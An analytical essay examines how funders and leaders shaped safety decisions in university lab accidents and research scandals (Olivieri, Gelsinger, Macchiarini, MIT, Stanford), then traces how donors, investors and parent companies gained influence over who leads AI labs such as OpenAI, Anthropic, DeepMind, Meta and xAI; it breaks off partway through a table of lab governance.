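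In 2011, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, published its findings on an accident at Texas Tech. The Department of Homeland Security had paid for the explosives research through a center led by Northeastern University. The board found that the department's agreement with Northeastern contained no safety requirements specific to this work, and called this a missed opportunity to prevent the accident. The department could easily have required a written limit on how much explosive a student could make.

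University leaders had missed opportunities too. The same research group had had two earlier near misses, and the university had no good system for learning from them. Some professors saw safety inspections as an intrusion on their academic freedom, and the safety office did not report to anyone with direct authority over their research. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that universities have their safety staff report to someone who can make researchers change what they do.

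Leaders at UCLA and Texas Tech left safety largely to individual professors and did too little to make sure they acted on warnings. At UCLA, inspectors had identified a specific danger, but nobody made the laboratory correct it in time. At Texas Tech, the near misses should have prompted someone to check how much explosive the students were making.

The evidence about funders is much better for Texas Tech than for UCLA. The Chemical Safety Board did not fully investigate Sangji's death, and California's regulator mainly examined whether her employer had broken the law. So the lack of an official finding about UCLA's funders does not show that they had no influence.

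Neither investigation found that a funder had demanded faster work or had influenced who ran the laboratory. At Texas Tech, investigators documented that the funder had not asked for precautions. The Department of Homeland Security and Northeastern began to require them after the explosion. Later commentators have often blamed competition for grants and publications, which gives professors a reason to hurry, and they may well be right.

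## What do university research scandals show about donors, boards and leaders?

Both money and pride in a famous scientist have given some university leaders a reason to neglect warnings. In the best-documented of five well-known scandals, a Toronto doctor lost her post after warning patients about a drug, while her university was hoping for a large gift from the manufacturer. None of the five scandals clearly involved a board replacing a cautious leader with a risk-taker.

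Investigators of the laboratory accidents at UCLA and Texas Tech learned little about the funders' motives. Inquiries into scandals often reveal more, because they collect letters, contracts and minutes. These can help show who gave a warning, who depended on the money, who made the decision and who lost their position.

### Nancy Olivieri and the drug company

People with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, need regular transfusions, which slowly overload their organs with iron. Patients had to infuse the standard treatment for this overload under the skin, which many found hard to keep up. In the 1990s Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children and a professor at the University of Toronto, was testing deferiprone, a drug they could swallow instead.

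The fullest account is *The Olivieri Report* (2001), an inquiry by three academics for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). Canada's Medical Research Council turned down Olivieri's application for a larger trial and suggested finding a company to share the cost. Apotex, a generic drug maker, agreed in 1993. Its contract for the new trial let it keep the results secret until a year after the trial ended, which the university's policy allowed.

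In 1996 Olivieri concluded that deferiprone was losing its effect in some patients, and the head of the hospital's research ethics board told her to inform the people in the trials. On May 24, four days after she submitted new consent forms, Apotex ended both of her Toronto trials and threatened legal action if she told anyone about her conclusion. Apotex called the matter a scientific disagreement. In February 1997 she concluded that the drug might also worsen liver scarring. Despite further threats, she told her patients and the regulators, and began moving the patients back to the standard drug.

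Apotex had no contractual basis for these threats, because Olivieri had found both risks in data from an older, long-term trial whose contract had no secrecy clause. Nobody seems to have realized this at the time.

The university had been seeking a large gift from Apotex since 1991. In the spring of 1998 the two sides agreed in principle on 20 million Canadian dollars for the university and 10 million for its teaching hospitals. It would have been the university's largest gift ever. Federal money also depended on it, because a federal fund had promised $25.6 million toward a $92 million research center only if the university found matching money.

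In 1996 the dean of medicine, Arnold Aberman, asked Apotex to stop threatening Olivieri. Apotex kept threatening her and sent the dean copies of some of its letters. CAUT found that the university took no further effective action until January 1999. Later that year, after Apotex's chairman asked for help, the university's president, Robert Prichard, wrote to tell Canada's prime minister that the university could lose Apotex's gift because of planned changes to drug patent rules. Prichard soon apologized and called the letter a mistake. The government went ahead with the changes, and Apotex withdrew from the gift agreement, though it later gave between $5 million and $10 million.

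The letter is direct evidence that the university would use its influence for a donor, but there is no direct evidence that the hope of a gift made the university slow to defend Olivieri. The inquiry warned that administrators negotiating with a donor may struggle to stay objective about that donor's disputes. That is plausible but hard to prove from meeting minutes.

### Why Olivieri lost her post

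On January 6, 1999, the hospital removed Olivieri as director of its program for inherited blood disorders, without letting her answer the charges. The same day, it ordered her and three colleagues who had supported her not to discuss their concerns in public. In the letter dismissing her, the hospital gave ten reasons, mostly failures as an administrator, and did not mention Apotex. She and the hospital had been arguing since before the drug dispute about staff and a plan to move sickle cell patients to regional hospitals. But in the letters ordering silence, the hospital did complain of efforts to discredit its leaders over Apotex.

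The proposed gift does not explain her removal well. Six months earlier, the hospital's executives and members of its foundation's board had declined to take part in the gift, citing the controversy. Prichard, who wanted the gift, told the hospital two days before it removed her that removing her without a hearing was improper. He then helped negotiate an agreement that, on January 25, restored her authority over patients and research but not her title.

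The hospital did not replace Olivieri with a risk-taker either. She told the inquiry that two days after her removal, a superior asked her to continue the work because nobody else had her expertise.

Apotex probably had more influence through research grants. Around the time the trials ended, it gave $250,000 to Gideon Koren, who had run them with Olivieri. He later published favorable findings about deferiprone without mentioning the company's support or the risks she had identified. He sent anonymous letters attacking her and her supporters, and denied sending them until DNA evidence identified him. The university and the hospital disciplined him in 2000 but did not dismiss him, though they said they had grounds to.

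### What the hospital, the university and Apotex said

The hospital relied on a 1998 review it had commissioned from Arnold Naimark of the University of Manitoba. Shuchman's *Independent review adds to controversy at Sick Kids* reports that the chair of the hospital's board said the review had found no evidence that managers ever compromised patient safety. Naimark faulted Olivieri for not promptly reporting the second risk to the ethics board. But he also criticized the hospital for failing to support her publicly, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Drug Trials Controversy*.

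The 2001 inquiry rejected the university's claim that its dean had successfully protected Olivieri in 1996, because the threats against her had continued. It also rejected the claim that university policy would have forbidden the contract she signed, because the policy allowed a year's secrecy. Naimark had criticized Olivieri for not reporting the second risk to the ethics board, but the inquiry found that she had no duty to report it because Apotex had ended the trials by the time she found it.

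In 1998 Apotex alleged to regulators that Olivieri had broken the rules of the trials, and said this was why it had ended the trials. It had given a different reason in 1996.

A professors' association that had already taken Olivieri's side commissioned the inquiry, so readers might doubt its findings. However, the inquiry's members were unpaid, and they also criticized the association for acting too late. Ontario's medical regulator, which took advice from outside experts and decided independently of the inquiry, also cleared Olivieri of the hospital's complaints about her care of patients. The inquiry's members, Thompson, Baird and Downie (2002), report in *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* that the regulator called her advice to patients to have liver biopsies "not only reasonable, but commendable".

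The FDA approved deferiprone in 2011 for thalassemia patients whose earlier treatment had not worked well enough (FDA, 2011). Apotex was therefore right that the drug could be useful. That does not justify withholding information from patients, because people in a trial can give informed consent only if doctors tell them about a risk once there are reasonable grounds to suspect it.

### Jesse Gelsinger and the company behind the institute

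Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) infused a weakened cold virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene into his liver. The trial tested safety as a step toward a treatment for babies with the severe form, and he did not expect it to cure him. He died of multiple organ failure four days after the infusion.

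James Wilson directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy. While still at the University of Michigan, he had helped found Genovo, a company that had the rights to market his discoveries, according to a textbook chapter by Steinbrook. By 1999 Genovo was giving the institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson and his family owned 30% of the company in non-voting shares, and Penn owned 3.2%.

When Penn approved the arrangement, its internal documents implied that Wilson's stake was worth between $28.5 million and $33 million. At the same price per share, Penn's stake would have been worth a little over $3 million, less than Genovo gave the institute in a single year. Penn's dependence on these annual payments was probably a stronger reason to keep the company happy than its shares were.

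Penn's conflict-of-interest committee examined the arrangement in 1994 and raised serious concerns. It also concluded that Wilson's research could lead to important medical advances, and the university let him keep his stake.

There had also been medical warnings. Earlier patients in the trial had shown serious liver reactions, and monkeys had died after receiving high doses of a related virus. The consent form did not mention the monkeys' deaths. After Gelsinger's death, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that the researchers had failed to report some of the patients' reactions promptly and should have paused the trial. It also said that Gelsinger's ammonia level was too high for him to receive the infusion under the trial's rules.

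Arthur Caplan, Penn's best-known bioethicist, had advised the researchers to use adults with the mild disease because the parents of dying babies might be too desperate to consent freely. His argument was serious, but he was not well placed to give independent advice. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gelsinger Family and University Settle* shows that he held a professorship in the department that Wilson chaired.

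Wilson has denied that money influenced him, and he did not enroll or treat the patients himself. He also had a motive unrelated to his shares, since whoever first made gene therapy work would become famous. The documents prove that Wilson and Penn had a financial interest in the research, but not that either would have been more careful without it. A comparison with similar trials whose leaders owned no shares would be better evidence.

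Gelsinger's family sued in 2000 and settled within weeks. In 2005 Penn paid $517,496 to resolve federal allegations of false statements about the study, and a children's hospital in Washington paid a similar amount, Penn Almanac reported. Everyone involved maintained that their conduct had been "at all times lawful and appropriate", according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case*. Penn's payment was about an eighth of Genovo's annual funding for the institute, so it was a weak deterrent.

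Penn stopped the institute's human trials in 2000. Wilson gave up a lesser post that year and the directorship in 2002, but he remained a professor. The settlement restricted future clinical research by Wilson and two other investigators. Wilson still worked for the university in 2005 but had not studied human subjects since January 2000, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn settles gene therapy lawsuit* (2005). (The dean who had recruited Wilson lost his job in early 2000, but Penn's hospitals had been losing huge sums, which is a sufficient explanation.)

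### Paolo Macchiarini and the Karolinska Institute

The Karolinska Institute is a medical university in Stockholm whose professors choose the winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine. In 2010 it recruited Paolo Macchiarini, an Italian surgeon who was becoming famous for replacing damaged windpipes. He also worked as a surgeon at Karolinska University Hospital, a separate institution, where in 2011 and 2012 he gave three patients plastic windpipes seeded with their own stem cells, without adequate animal tests first. Two of the patients had died by early 2014, and the third died in 2017.

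The Karolinska Institute received its first warnings about Macchiarini before it hired him. Sten Heckscher, the former judge who later led the inquiry, said Macchiarini's references were the worst he had ever seen, according to Science|Business' *Karolinska sharply criticised in enquiry into Macchiarini misconduct case*. People had also accused Macchiarini of putting false information in his CV. Harriet Wallberg, the vice-chancellor who ran the institute, was involved in recruiting him, and staff below her became less strict about the rules.

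In 2014 four doctors at the hospital complained that Macchiarini's papers described his patients as much healthier than their medical records did. Wallberg's successor, Anders Hamsten, asked a retired professor, Bengt Gerdin, for an outside review of seven papers. Gerdin's *Statement of opinion on assignment ref. 2-2184/2014* (2015) concluded that there had been misconduct. Hamsten overruled him that August. According to Karolinska Institutet (2015), Hamsten accepted that the papers had flaws and that Macchiarini had sometimes acted without due care, but decided that this did not amount to misconduct.

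In November the institute employed Macchiarini as a researcher for another year. Gerdin studied Hamsten's decision on his own initiative and wrote to Hamsten in December that he stood by his own conclusion, according to Karolinska Institutet's *The Macchiarini case*.

Swedish public television broadcast a documentary about the operations in January 2016. Hamsten resigned in February, saying he had misjudged Macchiarini, and the institute dismissed the surgeon in March. In September, Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg (2016), in *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case*, found that the institute had improperly pushed through his recruitment and a 2013 contract extension. They also held it partly responsible for the transplants, although the hospital had carried them out.

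For Better Science (2016) noted that Lars Leijonborg, the chairman of the institute's board, had resigned days before the report came out. The government then removed the remaining board members who had served during the affair and dismissed Wallberg from her new job as head of Sweden's higher education authority. In 2023 an appeal court sentenced Macchiarini to two and a half years in prison for gross assault against the three patients. He had argued that he was trying to save their lives.

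Prestige explains the leaders' conduct better than money does. The government paid for much of the institute's work, and no company or donor is known to have pressed it to hire Macchiarini. A separate inquiry into the hospital found that it wanted to end his contract while the institute wanted to keep him, as Karolinska Institutet (2016) acknowledged. The hospital had to look after the patients, and the institute had more to gain from a star professor's reputation.

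Money may still have played some part. In February 2015, the Hong Kong businessman Lau Ming-wai gave the institute $50 million for a center in reparative medicine, which includes growing replacement tissue. Hamsten cleared Macchiarini six months later, and finding him guilty of misconduct would have been awkward for the new center. But the institute had ignored warnings about Macchiarini since 2010, so the gift cannot explain most of its support for him.

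In 2018 the institute, under a new vice-chancellor, found Macchiarini and six of his co-authors guilty of misconduct. One of the six was among the four doctors who had complained. Whistleblowers are still responsible for bad papers they co-authored, but the decision may discourage others from reporting a colleague when doing so would expose their own work.

### Jeffrey Epstein's gifts to MIT

Jeffrey Epstein's gifts to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the inquiry at Stanford show how much influence donors and trustees can have, though neither case concerned dangerous research. Epstein, a financier, had pleaded guilty in 2008 to sexual offenses, one of them involving a minor. MIT commissioned a law firm to investigate his gifts. *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) lists ten,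 worth $850,000 in total, including nine made after his conviction. The MIT Media Lab, which studies how people use technology, received $525,000 of this, and the engineering professor Seth Lloyd received $225,000.

MIT Technology Review reported that three MIT vice presidents knew about Jeffrey Epstein's conviction and let the Media Lab accept his money on condition that the gifts stayed anonymous. They could say they had broken no rule, because MIT had no policy on controversial donors. They could also say that anonymity would stop Epstein from using the gifts to repair his reputation. Anonymity also kept most of the staff from objecting, because they did not know about the gifts. At least one fundraiser at the lab did know and raised concerns as early as 2014.

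Joi Ito, the lab's director, once suggested swapping donations with another person's foundation to get around the problem, according to Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020). Epstein's gifts were well under 1% of the lab's budget, but he claimed credit for millions of dollars from richer donors, so Ito may have valued him more for his connections. Epstein had also invested in Ito's private funds. A donor can therefore have influence even when the institution does not need the gift.

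Ito apologized and resigned in September 2019, after *The New Yorker* reported that the lab had concealed Epstein's role. MIT placed Lloyd on paid leave because he had deliberately not told administrators about two of the gifts, according to MIT Technology Review's *Epstein update* (2020). The investigators found that MIT's president, Rafael Reif, had played no part in approving the money, although he had signed a letter thanking Epstein for a gift in 2012.

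### The Stanford trustees and their president

In late 2022, Stanford's student newspaper reported that scientists suspected altered images in papers by the university's president, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne. The trustees set up a special committee, which hired a former federal judge and a panel of scientists to investigate. One trustee left the committee after the newspaper revealed that his investment firm held $18 million of shares in a company that Tessier-Lavigne had co-founded.

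In July 2023 the panel reported that at least four papers on which he was a principal author contained manipulated data. It found that he had not falsified any data himself or known about the manipulation at the time, but had failed to correct the record properly. It also rejected the most serious allegation, about a 2009 paper on Alzheimer's disease, according to Newsday's *Stanford University president to resign following concerns about his research* (2023).

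Tessier-Lavigne resigned as president of Stanford but kept his professorship. In his letter to Stanford University (2023), he stressed that the panel had cleared him of fraud. The chair of the trustees linked his departure to the report's effect on "his ability to lead Stanford", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford president resigns over manipulated research, will retract at least three papers* (2023). The investigators may have missed some evidence, because they would not guarantee anonymity and some witnesses refused to talk to them.

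The trustees acted without any known pressure from a donor. They showed that a board can investigate its own chief executive thoroughly, at least when newspapers have already begun investigating.

### Who lost their posts

| Case | Who warned | Who depended on the money | Who decided | Who lost a post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivieri | Olivieri | Koren, for research; the university, for a new center | Hospital managers | Olivieri, who regained her authority after 19 days |
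| Gelsinger | Penn's conflict-of-interest committee, about Wilson's shares | Wilson and his institute | Penn's leaders on the shares; the researchers on the trial | Wilson, as director |
| Macchiarini | Referees, four doctors and Gerdin | No clear dependence on one funder | Wallberg and Hamsten | Macchiarini, Hamsten, Wallberg and board members |
| MIT | A fundraiser | The Media Lab and Lloyd, to a small extent | Ito and three vice presidents | Ito |
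| Stanford | Outside scientists and student journalists | No known donor involved | The trustees | Tessier-Lavigne |

Only Olivieri lost a post after warning about a danger. She ran a clinical program rather than an institution, and her dismissal had other possible causes. Most of the others who lost posts had ignored warnings or failed to deal with problems. We would expect the opposite if boards and funders usually removed cautious leaders and kept risk-takers.

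However, their superiors seldom acted first. Hamsten resigned after a television documentary and Ito after a magazine article. Penn's leaders let Wilson remain director for more than two years after a patient died. Any of these institutions might have kept the same people in their posts if the public had never found out.

### Why known scandals give a biased picture

Scandals include only cases where something went wrong and outsiders learned of it, so studying scandals alone can make money look more or less harmful than it is.

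News coverage can make donors seem to be involved in a larger share of scandals than they are. Suppose 1,000 researchers warn their universities about a danger, and 200 of the warnings concern a large donor's project. The universities punish 10% of the researchers in each group, 20 in donor cases and 80 in the others, so donors have no effect on how universities treat researchers. But journalists like stories about money, so they expose half of the donor cases and only a twentieth of the others. The public hears about ten donor cases and four others, and concludes that 71% of the punishments involve donors, when only 20% do.

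The bias can also make donors look less harmful. A company that silences a researcher leaves no scandal for anyone to study. The inquiry into Olivieri's case saw contracts from elsewhere in Canada and from the United States with stricter secrecy clauses than hers. Institutions had approved these contracts and researchers had signed them. Nobody knows whether any of those clauses hid a risk to patients. Olivieri's case might have stayed private without the four colleagues who kept supporting her and the physicians' defense organization that paid for lawyers.

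Studying scandals also leaves out most of the cases that institutions handled well. A university president who turns down a gift, or calmly backs a researcher until the company gives up, will rarely attract an inquiry. The Toronto hospital kept its distance from a donor by refusing to take part in the Apotex gift, but this became public only because the rest of the story went so badly.

These five cases can show how donors and leaders put safety or integrity at risk, but not how often they do. To estimate that, researchers could study every company-funded trial at a group of universities over ten years, including those that caused no trouble. For each trial in which someone reported an unexpected danger, they could record what happened to that person, then compare universities that relied heavily on the trial's funder with those that did not. The records would be hard to get, particularly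 from universities that had treated these people badly.

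## How did donors, investors and parent companies gain a say over who leads AI labs?

Donors, investors and parent companies gained influence over AI labs mainly because computing cost far more than the labs' founders could pay, but not all of them got a say over who was in charge. OpenAI's biggest early donor asked for the top job and was refused, while a charity that gave less got a seat on the board. Microsoft, Google and Amazon invested billions without getting a vote, and Google bought DeepMind outright. Meta and xAI are each controlled by a founder whom outside investors cannot remove.

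### Elon Musk's money

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in December 2015. The nonprofit aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The founders worried that Google, which owned DeepMind, would get there first. In a November 2015 email published by OpenAI (2024), Altman proposed requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity, so safety was supposed to depend on who sat on the board from the beginning.

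Musk pledged $1 billion to OpenAI but gave roughly $38 million in quarterly donations and rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). In late 2017 he put his share of the cash donations at 70%, according to co-founder Greg Brockman's notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026). The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, Fortune (2024) reported.

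At least one founder had expected this dependence to cause trouble. Before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to join OpenAI, predicted in a text message that the work would become very stressful and that this would be "hard to stop" because Musk was paying. The message came out at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which KTVU covered in *Live updates*.

### Musk's bid for control

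By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's researchers had concluded that progress depended on much bigger computers. Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. The founders agreed that they would need a for-profit company to raise that much, but they could not agree on who would control it.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and own most of the shares. Altman testified that Musk first suggested 90%, and a message from that September put the figure at 50% to 60%. He also proposed a board with four directors chosen by the first investors, mostly himself, and three seats held by his three co-founders. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, because the board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 members.

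Under Musk's plan, nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of his four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, where the four were a majority, instead of letting it grow to 16, where they would have had only a quarter of the votes. Musk may not have intended this, since he also wrote that he should probably lose if everyone else on the board opposed him. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so.

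On September 20, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they had been wrong to come close to accepting his plan, which they wrote could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They admitted that they had not raised this earlier because they were afraid of damaging the relationship or losing him as a partner, and that hoping for a financial return within two or three years had affected their judgment. The emails contain no earlier threat from Musk, so his importance to the project may have been enough to keep them quiet.

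Musk replied nine minutes later that he would no longer fund OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. OpenAI's lawyer said at the trial that the quarterly gifts of $5 million had already stopped in May, though Musk went on paying rent until 2020. In October 2017 he asked for two more seats on the nonprofit's board but did not get them. He then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. He left the board in February 2018.

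Altman became chief executive after Musk left, and ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces his appointment to the 2017 power struggle. In the same email, his co-founders Brockman and Sutskever also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgment and did not understand why the title mattered so much to him. Altman may also have gained some influence through money. In August 2017, Musk's wealth manager warned Musk that Altman had given Brockman a deal worth $10 million, and predicted that it would make Brockman more loyal to Altman.

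### Was Musk the less cautious candidate?

Two witnesses at the trial described Musk as careless about safety. Josh Achiam, a safety researcher, said Musk told staff in February 2018 that he would pursue AGI at Tesla. Achiam objected that racing to build it would be unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass". Brockman testified that Musk said he would not work on safety because catching up with Google mattered more.

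Both witnesses had a lot to lose if Musk won the case, since Achiam's stake in OpenAI was worth more than $50 million and Brockman's about $30 billion. But many employees attended the meeting, and Achiam said that colleagues later gave him a trophy for speaking up, so he probably did not invent the argument. Still, an objection at one meeting is weak evidence that Musk was a risk-taker, and Altman had not yet led the lab, so he had no comparable record. The jury did not settle the matter, because it found that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported.

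The emails show that Musk, a donor with no shares in OpenAI, pushed for speed as hard as an investor might have. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and needed "immediate and dramatic action". In 2025 he tried again to gain control, joining a group of investors who offered $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets, but the bid failed.

### A grant that came with a board seat

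In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, said it expected the partnership to do more good than the money itself.

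Open Philanthropy openly tried to make OpenAI more careful through Holden Karnofsky's seat on its board. But one director cannot choose a chief executive alone, and Karnofsky had personal ties to the lab. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI. The siblings later helped found Anthropic, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021.

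Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that year, and in 2023 she was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman. The grant had ended long before the dismissal, and there is no public sign that Open Philanthropy had a right to choose her. It may have influenced the board more by introducing people who shared its concerns than through any power the grant gave it.

### How Microsoft gained influence without a vote

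OpenAI turned to Microsoft for the money that Musk no longer provided. As Fortune (2025) explains, Microsoft and other backers would not put in billions of dollars without the prospect of a return. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The nonprofit's board still controlled the company and chose its chief executive. Altman wrote in 2022 that the board could even cancel all the equity if safety required it.

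Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and a reported $10 billion from 2023. It had no vote on the board, although Open Philanthropy had received one for $30 million. But OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had a license to use OpenAI's technology. An institution can replace a donor who gives $20 million a year much more easily than it can replace a company that supplies most of its computing. That dependence mattered in November 2023, when Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him.

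Brockman testified that Microsoft played no part in OpenAI's decision to become a for-profit business. According to Altman, Microsoft could commercialize AGI only if OpenAI did, so OpenAI could still hold back a dangerous system. Both men had reason to play down Microsoft's power. Even if they were right about its legal rights, a chief executive who held back a product would still have needed Microsoft's computers.

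People disagree about whether OpenAI needed investors. Musk's lawyer pointed out at the trial that Stanford had raised more than $3 billion in donations in a single year. That is as much as Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by the end of 2021, but Stanford has had more than a century to produce wealthy graduates. In 2017 Musk himself had told Brockman that nobody would donate $10 billion. He was probably right, and a lab with OpenAI's ambitions would have had to accept investors or a parent company sooner or later, though OpenAI could have chosen to be less ambitious.

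OpenAI removed the cap on profits in October 2025, when its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation. Microsoft held about 27% of the shares after the change. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. In May 2026 the two boards were identical except for one person, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, so the Foundation is unlikely to overrule the company often.

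### Anthropic's investors

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. No funder picked Amodei as chief executive; he was already leading the company when investors backed it. The founders also tried to limit investors' power to replace him.

One of Anthropic's largest early investors was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. FTX held roughly 8% of Anthropic until its bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Amodei later said he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and give him only non-voting shares. If the shares had carried votes, the estate would have had good reason to sell them to the highest bidder, because it had to raise as much money as possible for FTX's creditors.

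Other investors did get a seat on Anthropic's board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) described the board shortly before the company went public. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei to two of the seven seats. Holders of voting preferred shares, which investors typically buy, elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, controlled the other four seats, one of which was vacant.

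Razavi alone could not have dismissed Amodei, but an earlier version of Anthropic's charter gave the investors' director more than an ordinary vote. Certain decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61% of the board, meaning five directors on a full board of seven. A confidential agreement listed those decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included hiring or firing the chief executive.

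The investors' separate seat seems to have disappeared when Anthropic went public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that all shareholders with a general vote now elect three directors, and that the founders hold 50.1% of that vote. The trust still elects four. Anthropic's founders had more voting power after the IPO, although going public usually makes founders easier to remove.

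### What Google and Amazon can do without votes

When Anthropic went public, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google owned 13.4%, according to the company's prospectus (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). These shares carry no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that non-voting shares belong mostly to "strategic business partners" and generally gain a vote if the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. Fortune (2026) reported that a contract also capped Google's stake at 15%.

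Google and Amazon are also Anthropic's suppliers, sales channels and competitors. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses all the computing it pays for. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of its revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic warned in its filing that these relationships create conflicts of interest.

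Contracts like these can discourage caution even if nobody at Google or Amazon intends it. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Google could make $30 billion of its promised funding depend on revenue targets. If Anthropic needed a new model to reach such a target and its chief executive wanted to delay the model for three months of safety tests, the delay could cost the company billions, even if Google never contacted the company about it.

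This pressure has weakened. Zinner explains that Google paid part of the money early by buying shares when Anthropic went public, which left about $10 billion still to come. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales as a whole, but it also had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due within a year, probably nearly all for computing, so it still cannot easily afford a long pause in sales. Zinner also notes that suppliers' rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Here, as in Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI before November 2023, there is good evidence that a funder could influence the lab's leaders but little evidence that it tried.

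### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders had asked for an ethics board to oversee how Google used their technology, and Google agreed. Google never published the members' names, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015, at SpaceX. Elon Musk attended, and helped found OpenAI a few months later. As far as outsiders know, the ethics board had no power to appoint or dismiss DeepMind's leaders, so it might not have protected them even if it had met regularly.

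The founders then spent years trying to get more independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure similar to a nonprofit's, because they believed that no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, its income came from other parts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Alphabet had written off DeepMind's £1.1 billion debt. The founders could have left and taken researchers with them, but they would have needed someone else to pay for the computers.

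Google refused to give up control of DeepMind when Hassabis asked, but it did not punish him for asking. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put him in charge of the combined lab. A parent company that refuses to give up control may therefore still be happy with the leader who asked for it. It also has less reason to replace that leader, because it can overrule him on anything important.

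In a September 2017 email, OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". By then Hassabis was trying to take control of DeepMind away from Google. However, a lab independent of its parent company can still depend heavily on one person.

### Founder control at Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta although he owns only about 13% of the company, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He can therefore elect the directors who are supposed to supervise him. When he decided to rebuild Meta's AI research in 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and he put its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI lab.

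Investors do not seem to have pushed Zuckerberg into spending so much on AI. Meta's share price fell about 11% in a day that October, after the company said its AI spending would grow even faster. At another company, shareholders might have threatened to replace the chief executive, but Zuckerberg could ignore his. They were worried about their money rather than dangerous AI, but they would probably have preferred a more careful leader.

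Musk started xAI in March 2023. It raised billions from outside investors, but he kept control. It began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation, and gave up that status in 2024. Since February 2026 it has been part of SpaceX, which Musk also controls. He now has the kind of power his co-founders refused him at OpenAI. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether a for-profit AI company creates a safety risk. He said it does, and agreed that this applied to xAI.

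These two companies show that an AI lab's leader doesn't need pressure from investors to take risks. If Zuckerberg or Musk ignores a documented warning, it could be because of competition, ambition or a sincere belief that the danger is small, but not because a board replaced someone more cautious. Investors' money still makes such risk-taking possible, at least at xAI. Meta can pay for much of its research from advertising.

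Founder control can also protect a cautious leader from impatient shareholders. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's shares with those of Meta and Musk's companies. Founder control makes safety depend more on the founder's character. This fits the studies of workplace injuries, which found that a chief executive's background or overconfidence mattered most when the executive had the most power. If a founder's judgment gets worse, there may be nobody who can do anything about it.

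### Who can appoint and dismiss the head of each lab

The table shows who has the legal power at the end of 2026. Several of the funders in the last column could still make a leader's position very difficult by withholding money or computers.

| Lab | Who can appoint and dismiss its head | Who chooses those people | Funders without that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank |
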